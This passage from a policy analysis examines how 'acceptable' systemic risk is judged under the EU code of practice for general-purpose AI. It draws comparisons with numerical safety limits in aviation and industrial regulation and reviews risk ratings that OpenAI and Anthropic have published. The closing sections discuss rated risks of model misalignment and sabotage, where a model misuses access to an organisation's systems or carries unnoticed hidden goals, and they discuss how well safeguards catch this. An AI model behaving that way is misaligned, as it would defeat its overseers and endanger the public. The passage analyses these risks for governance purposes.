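If the risks are unacceptable, or the Signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add mitigations and repeat the assessment. In the running example, a provider with a 1% limit might add a safeguard it expects to hold the success rate at 5%. The added risk would fall from 1.4% to about 0.5% a year, and the model would pass. The new result depends on how well the safeguard works, which the safety margin must also allow for.

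Measure 7.2 requires the Signatory to justify in detail in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are much easier to identify with a numerical estimate than with a rating such as "moderate". For example, if 8% of serious attempts succeed, the provider would reach a 5% limit if criminals made 75 such attempts a year (75 × 8% − 1.0 = 5.0 successes, 1% of which cause EUR 1 billion in damage). It could list 75 attempts as a condition, or a lower number if it wants a margin. If that condition is met, it must update the report.

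Measure 7.2 also requires the company to describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. The Code doesn't specify who must decide. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, describes four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: overseeing the management of risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the process, and providing assurance that it works. A provider can satisfy the relevant Measure by giving ownership of the risk to executives who also run research or product development, but the executive in charge of monitoring must not have such a role. A provider could therefore let its head of product approve a release after an independent colleague has assessed the risk. This arrangement is common in business, but it leaves the final decision to someone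 who has an incentive to approve the release.

In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should naturally not put it on the market, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. She added that such statements might be part of the company's marketing.

Her remark is a sensible starting point, but the Code applies a different test. A model with very dangerous capabilities may still pose an acceptable risk if strong safeguards prevent people from using them, and Measure 4.2 allows a release in that case. Holding companies to their warnings may also tempt them to write "moderate" when they would otherwise write "critical". The remark works better as a demand for consistency. A provider that warns the public about its model should have to explain any calmer conclusion in its Model Report.

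### What "acceptable" can mean

The Commission's report on Commitment 8 interprets the Code from the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each rule. It also considers the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that a rule should have practical effect). EU lawyers usually use these methods, though nobody has to read Commitment 4 in the same way. The methods support at least five readings of the word "acceptable". The broadest leaves the standard to the provider, and the other four are standards that a provider might adopt or that the AI Office might expect.

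#### The provider has followed its own justified criteria

This reading has the clearest basis in the text. Signatories describe and justify how they will determine whether risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.2 refers back to that determination. The drafters could have set a common standard, but they removed the common scale of tiers they had proposed in an earlier draft. The reading also lets each provider choose criteria that suit its model, which makes sense while nobody agrees on the best method.

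Measure 4.1 provides the best argument that "acceptable" means more than meeting the Signatory's own criteria. It requires a Signatory to justify how the use of its criteria "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. If "acceptable" only meant that the model had met those criteria, any criteria would ensure it automatically, and there would be nothing to justify. The requirement has practical effect only if "acceptable" has some meaning outside the Signatory's Framework, even if the Code doesn't spell it out.

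Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects to the influence this gives providers. She argues that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. She says providers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. She partly overstates this, since Signatories must justify their acceptance criteria and keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. But her complaint about comparison is fair, because two providers can each fully describe their criteria in terms so different that nobody can tell which accepts more risk. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

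This reading is most defensible if the provider chooses the criteria but must justify them in terms of probability and severity. A provider could then adopt a 5% limit, but it would have to explain why a 5% chance of that much damage is acceptable to the people who would suffer it.

#### Capabilities are low or safeguards match them

On this reading, a risk is acceptable if the model's capabilities remain below a certain tier, or if the provider has put in place the safeguards for the tier the model has reached. This fits the Code's structure well, because the Framework must link each tier to mitigations. It also gives staff a rule they can apply by testing the model, looking up its tier and checking that the safeguards work.

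The rule assumes somebody has already worked out which safeguards are sufficient for which capabilities. Filters might be enough for a model that solves three-hour hacking tasks if few criminals use it, but too weak if thousands do. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" when people try to defeat them, but "sufficiently" raises the same question as "acceptable". To show that its safeguards match the model's capabilities, a provider would have to estimate how much risk remains once they are in place. This reading therefore helps organise the decision, but the decision still depends partly on the risk estimate.

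#### The model is no riskier than one already accepted

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a Signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model may have gone through the full process with an acceptable result, or it may have been on the market before the Code came out. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the Signatory must not expect materially different risk scenarios or know of differences that would increase the risk. The Signatory must justify the comparison in its Model Report.

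Comparisons of this kind are easier than absolute estimates because the errors in the two models' risk estimates largely cancel out. A provider may have little idea whether a model adds 0.8% or 2.6% a year and still have good evidence that it is no better at hacking than last year's model. It would also seem inconsistent to forbid a model while leaving an equally risky one on sale.

The argument is weakest when the reference is a model from before the Code. Its provider may never have estimated its risks in the way the Code now requires, and its presence on the market doesn't show that those risks are acceptable. A provider can't use it as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, but such grounds may be missing only because nobody has looked for them. A model's risks can also change after its release. One that few criminals knew how to use in 2024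 may be more dangerous now that they have had time to learn.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If a provider compared each new model only with the previous one and treated risk increases of up to 5% as measurement error, the risk could rise by 63% over ten generations (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without any model failing the comparison. Comparing every new model with the same reference would prevent this.

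Commitment 4 doesn't mention Appendix 2. Where the main text of the Code does refer to the appendix, it does so to reduce other duties. For example, the Signatory may not need to give independent evaluators free access to the model, publish summaries of its reports or update its Model Report every six months. Similarity to a reference model is therefore good evidence that a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't define acceptable risk that way.

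#### The marginal risk is small

A provider might instead accept a risk if its model adds little to the harm that would happen anyway. This is attractive in the running example, where the chance of a EUR 1 billion attack is already about 1% a year without the model. A 1% limit on the total risk would rule out any model that made such attacks even slightly more likely, and forbidding the model wouldn't remove the original 1%.

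The Code's descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks support this reasoning, and so does an exemption in Commitment 6. A Signatory doesn't have to carry out the Code's security mitigations for a model that is less capable than at least one model anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The main objection is that the estimated increase in risk depends on what the provider compares its model with. Suppose a rival has already released a model that is just as useful to attackers. Criminals could already carry out the 2.4 successful attacks a year, so releasing the provider's own model would add almost nothing. Each company can say this as long as the other's model is available, so neither takes responsibility for the 1.4% a year they have added together. Comparing with a world in which none of the competing models exists avoids this problem, but it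 makes the estimate more hypothetical.

Some Frameworks also contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a provider relax its own approach if competitors deploy increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. The AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the companies that have signed the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, the AI Office stressed that providers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the same position.

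The German trade publication Digital Magazin describes stricter conditions. It says that the AI Office, in a report of the meeting from 3 August, attached strict requirements on evidence and procedure to these clauses, so providers can't simply point to a competitor. It adds that providers must document which competing model they mean and which checks they will still carry out. CADE doesn't mention that last requirement, so it may be the magazine's own interpretation. Digital Magazin also reports that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

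The AI Office has therefore not ruled these clauses out, but most situations in which a provider would want to use one should not count as "exceptional". Competitors release more capable models every few months, so a clause triggered by each release would be routine. Measure 4.2 also contains no exception for competition. A provider that relies on such a clause still has to determine that the risks from its model are acceptable, and a rival's reckless release doesn't make the provider's own model less useful to criminals. At most, the rival's release can be evidence that withholding the provider's model would prevent less harm than before.

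#### The provider has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable

The last reading is that a risk becomes acceptable when the burden of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. The best support for this reading is that the Act requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks without stating a level at which they may stop. Safety law in other fields often weighs burden against benefit in this way. The Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 9 requires their providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

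The comparison with Article 9 also suggests a counterargument, because the legislators included a duty to reduce risks as far as possible for high-risk systems but left it out of Article 55. The Code doesn't clearly impose this duty either. It calls for further mitigations if the risks are unacceptable, and Measure 4.2 lets a Signatory proceed once it has determined that they are acceptable.

More seriously, this standard sets no upper limit on risk. If a model added a 20% chance per year of a disaster and no affordable safeguard could reduce it, the provider would have done everything reasonable and could release the model, though few people would call that risk acceptable. Article 9 avoids this result by treating risk reduction and acceptability as separate requirements.

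The same combination would work well for general-purpose models. Suppose the provider in the running example has a 5% limit and applies no margin. Its added risk of 1.4% is well under the limit, so the limit alone requires nothing more. But suppose a cheap safeguard could hold the success rate at 5%, which would cut the added risk to about 0.5%. If the provider declined to install it, it would have trouble explaining to the AI Office why it accepted almost three times as much risk as necessary, even though it was within its limit.

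## Numerical limits on risk in other industries, and whether AI should have them

Unlike the Code, some safety regimes specify how much risk is too much. Aviation authorities and Britain's workplace safety regulator publish figures. Under the EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents, some countries use numerical limits, while others meet the same duty without them. Even where limits exist, a risk estimate below them is rarely enough on its own to show that the risk is acceptable.

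### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

US rules require any "catastrophic" failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", but don't put a number on this. The number comes from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by severity and gives each class a maximum probability:

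| Class of failure | Typical effect on people on board | Permitted probability | Approximate maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

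The last figure comes from the British authorities that certified Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faulty systems caused 10% of them, so all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. An AI provider could divide up a limit on overall systemic risk in the same way, but it would have no accident rate to start from and no service record for checking whether the limit worked.

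An aircraft design must do more than meet the numerical limit. In general, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can occur, the design is unacceptable even if the failure's calculated probability is below one in a billion. The FAA describes its figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement.

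Manufacturers base their estimates on component failure rates, tests and the service history of similar systems. Component data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so a result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. If a manufacturer can't validate an important assumption, it should build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong. AI providers could use the same options for their safety margins.

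In a disputed case, the manufacturer has to make its argument to the FAA, which decides whether the design complies. The FAA advises companies to agree on their methods with it early. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same classes. When EASA proposed changes to its criteria in 2014, it published the comments it received and its replies in *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments*.

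This guidance excludes sabotage from its definition of external events, and the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies mainly to equipment failure, for which there are decades of data. Estimates of AI misuse are mostly about deliberate attacks, which the aviation figure doesn't cover.

### Britain: limits on the risk of death

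The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines an upper limit with a duty to keep reducing risk below it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands, according to a person's chance of dying from an activity each year:

- Unacceptable: more than 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk "in the wider interest of society". The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
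- Tolerable: between that limit and 1 in a million, but only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard known as ALARP.
- Broadly acceptable: below 1 in a million. The regulator wouldn't usually ask for more, though operators must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.

The courts defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a mine. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may decline a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a precaution is still compulsory when the burden somewhat outweighs the risk.

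How far a safety measure's costs must exceed its benefits before a company can reject it depends on the risk. For hazardous industrial sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefits for risks near the unacceptable limit, and a lower multiple for lower risks. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008.

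In the running example, the safeguard cuts the added risk from 1.4% to 0.5% a year. If each attack causes EUR 1 billion in damage, the safeguard would prevent an expected EUR 9 million in damage a year. With a multiple of three, the provider would have to install it unless it cost more than EUR 27 million a year.

This duty usually constrains risk more than the upper limits do, because the limits "rarely bite", as HSE puts it. In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. That rate comes from records of actual deaths, but the risk of rare disasters has to be modelled. For major industrial sites, HSE has a separate limit under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should not have an estimated frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the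 risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

HSE says all these figures are guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", but industry doesn't always treat them that way. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how companies use them.

HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what the ALARP standard means, and its inspectors rely heavily on professional judgement. In *Unicoin (Dartford) Ltd, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, a dispute about building near a hazardous site, the High Court saw no need to discuss the merits of the regulator's risk principles.

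### Seveso: one duty, several methods

The Seveso Directive is the closest parallel to the AI Act's duty on systemic risk. It requires companies that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. It sets no EU-wide maximum probability for such accidents, so national authorities decide how to judge whether a company has done enough.

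The Netherlands draws a contour on the map around a site to mark a given yearly risk of death. According to the consultancy Primatech (2012), this kind of measure does not account for whether anyone is actually there, so it gives the highest risk a person could face at that spot. France uses a graded scale of probability, with levels defined in both words and numbers. Germany relies more on the consequences of an accident than on its probability.

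Whether an authority considers probability or only consequences can greatly change where it allows housing. Suppose a plant has two possible accidents. A leak, expected once in 10,000 years, would kill anyone within 200 metres, and a burst tank, expected once in 10 million years, would kill anyone within 2 kilometres. If the limit for housing is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, people can live just outside the 200-metre line, because only the burst tank could kill them there. An authority that considered only consequences and planned for the burst tank would keep housing 2 kilometres away.

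The second authority could also plan for the leak and allow housing much closer. But it would then have decided that the burst tank was too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement about probability. Whoever sets AI risk tiers based only on capabilities has to make a similar judgement about which disasters are likely enough to guard against, even though the tiers appear not to depend on probability.

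#### How Britain and Ireland check companies' reports

Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, which it kept after leaving the EU. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety reports*, operators of sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must submit a safety report showing that they have taken "all measures necessary". The regulator treats this as the same test as ALARP.

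Under the withdrawn guidance, a company could demonstrate this with a qualitative assessment at the lowest levels of risk. As the risk approached the unacceptable limit, the company had to use a semi-quantitative assessment and then a full calculation. All companies had to follow established good practice, whatever their estimated risk. Those in the tolerable band also had to answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

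This seems circular, because the company needs to know the size of the risk to choose a method for estimating it. The regulator, HSE, solved this with quick calculation tools that gave its assessors a rough figure. Companies had been reluctant to pay for full calculations, and the tools helped assessors decide which companies needed them. HSE warned its inspectors that the inputs could be very uncertain and that the results were only an indication.

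A similar rule would suit the AI Act. A provider could describe a remote risk in words, but would have to use numbers for a model close to its highest risk tier. Recital (c) of the Code, on proportionality, already offers some support for this. But the rule would be harder to apply to AI, because some of the gravest AI risks, such as loss of control, are also the hardest to calculate, whereas a large chemical plant is usually well understood.

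When assessors disagreed about a safety report, the whole team had to decide together, and managers settled any remaining disagreement. In Ireland, which has regulations of the same name, the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) provides criteria for each part of a report. The inspector can accept a report that meets them. Otherwise, the inspector either asks for more information or rejects the report as seriously deficient, in which case the company must write a new one.

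The British system was weaker than it looks because its policy was not to enforce risk reductions where the only concern was societal risk, meaning the chance of many deaths in one accident. If no individual faced a high risk, companies were to adopt cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily. Most systemic risks from AI are like this, so limits on individual risk would miss the main concern. For example, a model might give each person in Europe only a tiny chance of dying in an epidemic that kills a great many people.

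### Using limits to set risk tiers for AI

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most companies that have set thresholds have chosen capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a GovAI paper, gives the best-developed argument for also using risk tolerances. A risk tolerance might specify that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

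They recommend that companies use such limits mainly to set their capability thresholds. A company would first choose a limit, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the threshold, and staff can test each new model against it.

In the running example, the provider's tier 2 would start too late under a 1% limit. The current model can solve hacking tasks of only up to three hours but already adds a 1.4% risk per year, so tier 2 would have to start below three hours instead of at eight.

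Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit to decide cases by itself. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too high if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate, or if the capability had large benefits. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to evaluate the model further or notify its board or the regulator, who might have a veto. The duty to notify is the more convincing part of the proposal, because it would apply even if the company treated the limit as only one consideration among many, which would make the limit itself easy to ignore.

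Risk limits also have advantages that capability thresholds lack. They can use the same unit for different risks, so a company can notice if it tolerates far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Companies have to choose the limits before they know how large the risk is, which makes it harder to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable. Limits also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

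A risk limit needs to specify the hazards, period and area it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. The total stayed about the same, but anyone who compared only the two figures would think the rule had become three times as lax. For AI, they suggest 12 months as a possible period and note that the area may have to be the whole world. A 12-month period would miss an attack that takes several years to prepare.

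Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), instead reads the ALARP bands into the Act itself. On this reading, prohibited AI practices are the unacceptable band, and high-risk systems are tolerable if their providers reduce the risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. The analogy is helpful, but Article 9's test of technical feasibility is stricter on its face because it doesn't mention cost. Article 9 also doesn't apply to general-purpose models.

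### Objections and replies

The main objection to numerical limits is that AI providers have no failure data comparable to what aircraft manufacturers have. Koessler and colleagues agree that this is the most important limitation, so they want limits to inform decisions rather than determine them. They suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve estimates.

This reply only partly succeeds. A company that uses a limit to set its capability thresholds still relies on the same doubtful estimates, and any mistake in them carries over into the thresholds. The benefit is that the company can make the estimates, and let outsiders criticise them, before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

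Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, and the older regimes offer limited help because the aviation figures exclude sabotage and the British limit for 50 deaths concerns industrial accidents. A limit can still cover deliberate harm, but a provider's risk estimate may be out of date within months, so the provider would have to compare it with the limit again whenever attackers changed their behaviour. Providers could also copy aviation's rule on single failures, which doesn't depend on a probability. For AI, this would mean that no single jailbreak may be enough to get dangerous help from a model. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend considering design principles such as redundancy and several layers of defence alongside the limit.

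The breadth of AI's uses is a reason to restrict the scope of numerical limits, not to reject them. Some critics of limits argue that AI is like electricity, a general-purpose technology whose developers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues think limits are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

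Limits also give companies an incentive to adjust their assumptions until they get a passing number. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different people about different steps of an attack, so that none of them knows which answer would bring the total below the limit. Someone would still have to combine their estimates and account for how the steps depend on each other.

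Without a limit, a company with the same incentive can report a high estimate honestly and then argue that the risk is acceptable. With a limit, the argument is about the estimate, for which a regulator can at least ask for evidence. This is an improvement only if the regulator has the staff and expertise to do so.

The remaining objection is about who has the right to set the limit. Other industries don't provide an obvious figure to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues lists a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times lower.

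Extending an industrial limit to AI can also produce an absurdly low figure. If the British limit for 50 deaths fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, as the COMAH guidance assumes, it would be 1 in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic of that size, before any further advance in AI, at 0.3%, which is 30,000 times that limit. The comparison is loose, because the limit applies to one industrial site and the forecast to the whole world. But it suggests that a limit for AI would have to apply to the risk a model adds, and that somebody would have to choose a new figure.

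That choice means deciding how much to value human lives and how to weigh possible disasters against benefits such as scientific discoveries. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make it. In reply to the objection, they note that companies already make this choice implicitly each time they release a model. Setting limits on harms to fundamental rights is even harder. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for these harms and that balancing them against AI's benefits takes political and ethical judgement.

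Britain's experience suggests how a regulator could get public backing for a limit. The British guidelines on tolerable risk began with a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and he recommended publishing a document to which the public, experts and Parliament could respond. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did so. The Commission could do the same for a few scenarios, such as an epidemic or a very large cyberattack, before it proposed any binding figure. In the meantime, providers could publish the limits they use themselves, giving the public something specific to criticise.

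## What providers have reported

Signatories give their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office and may publish only summaries, so a company whose public documents contain no probability estimate may still have given one to the AI Office. The public can judge only how a company describes its method and words its conclusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic published enough in 2026 to compare how they estimate systemic risks. Their documents do not show how other signatories, such as Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, make their estimates.

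### The published documents

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) is the company's own account of how its practices match the Code. It came out on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the duties on systemic risk. In it, OpenAI mentions its outside testers, its system cards (the testing reports AI companies publish with new models) and two frameworks, but gives no risk estimate in numbers or words.

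OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, describes the method. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under a California law on advanced AI.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework, but its best-known risk ratings come from a separate, voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its models every three to six months, and a system card for each new model explains whether that model changes the latest assessment. Anthropic says the policy may meet some regulatory requirements and that it deals with the rest in other documents, so these ratings aren't necessarily the estimates it gives the AI Office. The table includes the first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, and the *System Card* (2026) for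 Claude Opus 5.

| Document | Date | Probability | Severity | Tiers or thresholds | Case for acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, account of its practices | 31 July 2026 | None | None | None | Refers to its frameworks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In use by July 2026 | Says it estimates this for three of the four specified risks, but gives no values | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Three capability tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss of control | Remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" after safeguards and margins |
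| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 8 July 2026 | None; requires an assessment in each Risk Report | "Catastrophic", with COVID-19 as the comparison for new weapons | Four capability thresholds | Benefits must justify the risks |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | Overall ratings in words, from "very low" to "low" | Described mainly in words | Four types of threat | Passes a "societal cost-benefit test" |
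| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Overall ratings in words | "Catastrophic" | One weapons threshold treated as crossed | No riskier than earlier models, with the same protections |

### What OpenAI estimates

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for all four specified risks. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before release. That may be true for detecting and stopping manipulation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't estimate the risk, for example with a wide range based on past influence campaigns.

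The Code also requires tiers for all four risks, but the public framework has none for manipulation. The framework's tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", except those for risks from AI that improves itself.

For the three risks it does estimate, OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The tiers describe what a model could help somebody do, or do on its own. For cyber offence, they are roughly as follows:

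- Tier 1: the model is about as helpful as public sources, or helps with known methods of attack.
- Tier 2: it removes the obstacles that stop small groups from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- Tier 3: it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on its own.

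OpenAI says its cyber capability tiers incorporate risk estimates, but like other capability tiers, they don't indicate how likely harm is. The public descriptions of the tiers don't include a frequency of attacks or an amount of damage.

The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" resembles a condition that the March 2025 draft of the Code placed on giving estimates in numbers. The final Code has no such condition for making an estimate.

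The framework is more specific about severity. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal policy on severe risks, sets a much higher threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

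A cyberattack causing $20 billion in damage would therefore exceed the financial threshold in one document and fall far below the threshold in the other. When OpenAI published the newer framework, it said the older one remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Readers need to know which definition applies to interpret a claim that an OpenAI model has a low risk of severe harm.

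The reference to a single incident also works poorly for some risks. A thousand frauds of $1 million each would cause $1 billion in damage, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude such harms, but it doesn't specify how large they would have to be to qualify.

#### "Cannot rule out" and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety margin mainly concerns capabilities. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may later find better ways to get results from the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

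In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. It then assigned the model that level and released it with restricted functions.

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and would be accurate whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra had reached the level was 2% or 90%. It is still a sensible trigger for safeguards, because a mistake leads to unnecessary restrictions rather than a dangerous release. But neither "cannot rule out" nor "Critical" is an estimate of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

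The Code allows such a release if the safeguards make the risk acceptable, but it also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. "Critical" appears to correspond to tier 3 in the Frontier Governance Framework, and the public version has no fourth tier, so OpenAI would have to add one for cyber offence.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic gives its conclusions in words. It has rated misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, since at least *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Later ratings appear in its Risk Reports, its update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, and system cards such as the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. The rating changed in the August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

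| Date | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | All models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "very low" |
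| August 2026 | All models, up to 15 July | "low" |

According to Anthropic, the risk had risen before the headline rating changed. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the full rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Someone who compared only the headline ratings from February and July would have missed the increase.

#### What the words mean

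The summary of the February report gives no range for "very low" or "low". The closest it comes to defining them is two reference cases for sabotage, which means an AI model misusing its access to an organisation's systems. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what the models did. It would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

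These cases help readers understand which facts would change Anthropic's mind, but they are far apart and don't show where "very low" ends and "low" begins. Claude Opus 4.6 lay somewhere between them. Anthropic already used it heavily for its own coding, and the model could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability.

Interpreting the ratings depends just as much on the severity of the harms they cover. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A very low risk of such harms is compatible with a considerable risk of a EUR 1 billion cyberattack, which would be serious enough to count as systemic under the AI Act.

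Anthropic measures the severity of sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of a later catastrophe, and gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. In a hypothetical case, if the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and there is a 1% chance of sabotage that would raise it to 3%, the sabotage risk adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe (1% × 1 percentage point). It therefore matters whether "very low" describes the chance of sabotage or the chance of the catastrophe that might follow.

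#### What changed in August

Anthropic's July rating of "very low" applied only to Claude Opus 5, which the company judged no more capable overall than a model it had already assessed. The August rating of "low" covered all of the company's models up to 15 July, nine days before the release of Opus 5. These included a more experimental system called Model 2, which The Next Web says Anthropic has no plans to release. The change in rating therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5 became more dangerous within three weeks. Anthropic also used "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

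In the August report, Anthropic also came closer to the kind of risk calculation that engineers do for a reactor. It split the expected harm from misalignment into types and then into factors, and rated most of the factors in words. For example, it considers misbehaviour it already knows about likely to occur, but expects the harm to be low and its safeguards to catch most of the misbehaviour. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

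This structure lets readers see which step they disagree with, but they can't calculate a combined probability from words like "very unlikely". Suppose one step is rated "very unlikely" and there is a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the combined probability is 0.03%. If it means 2%, the result is 0.6%, which is 20 times as high.

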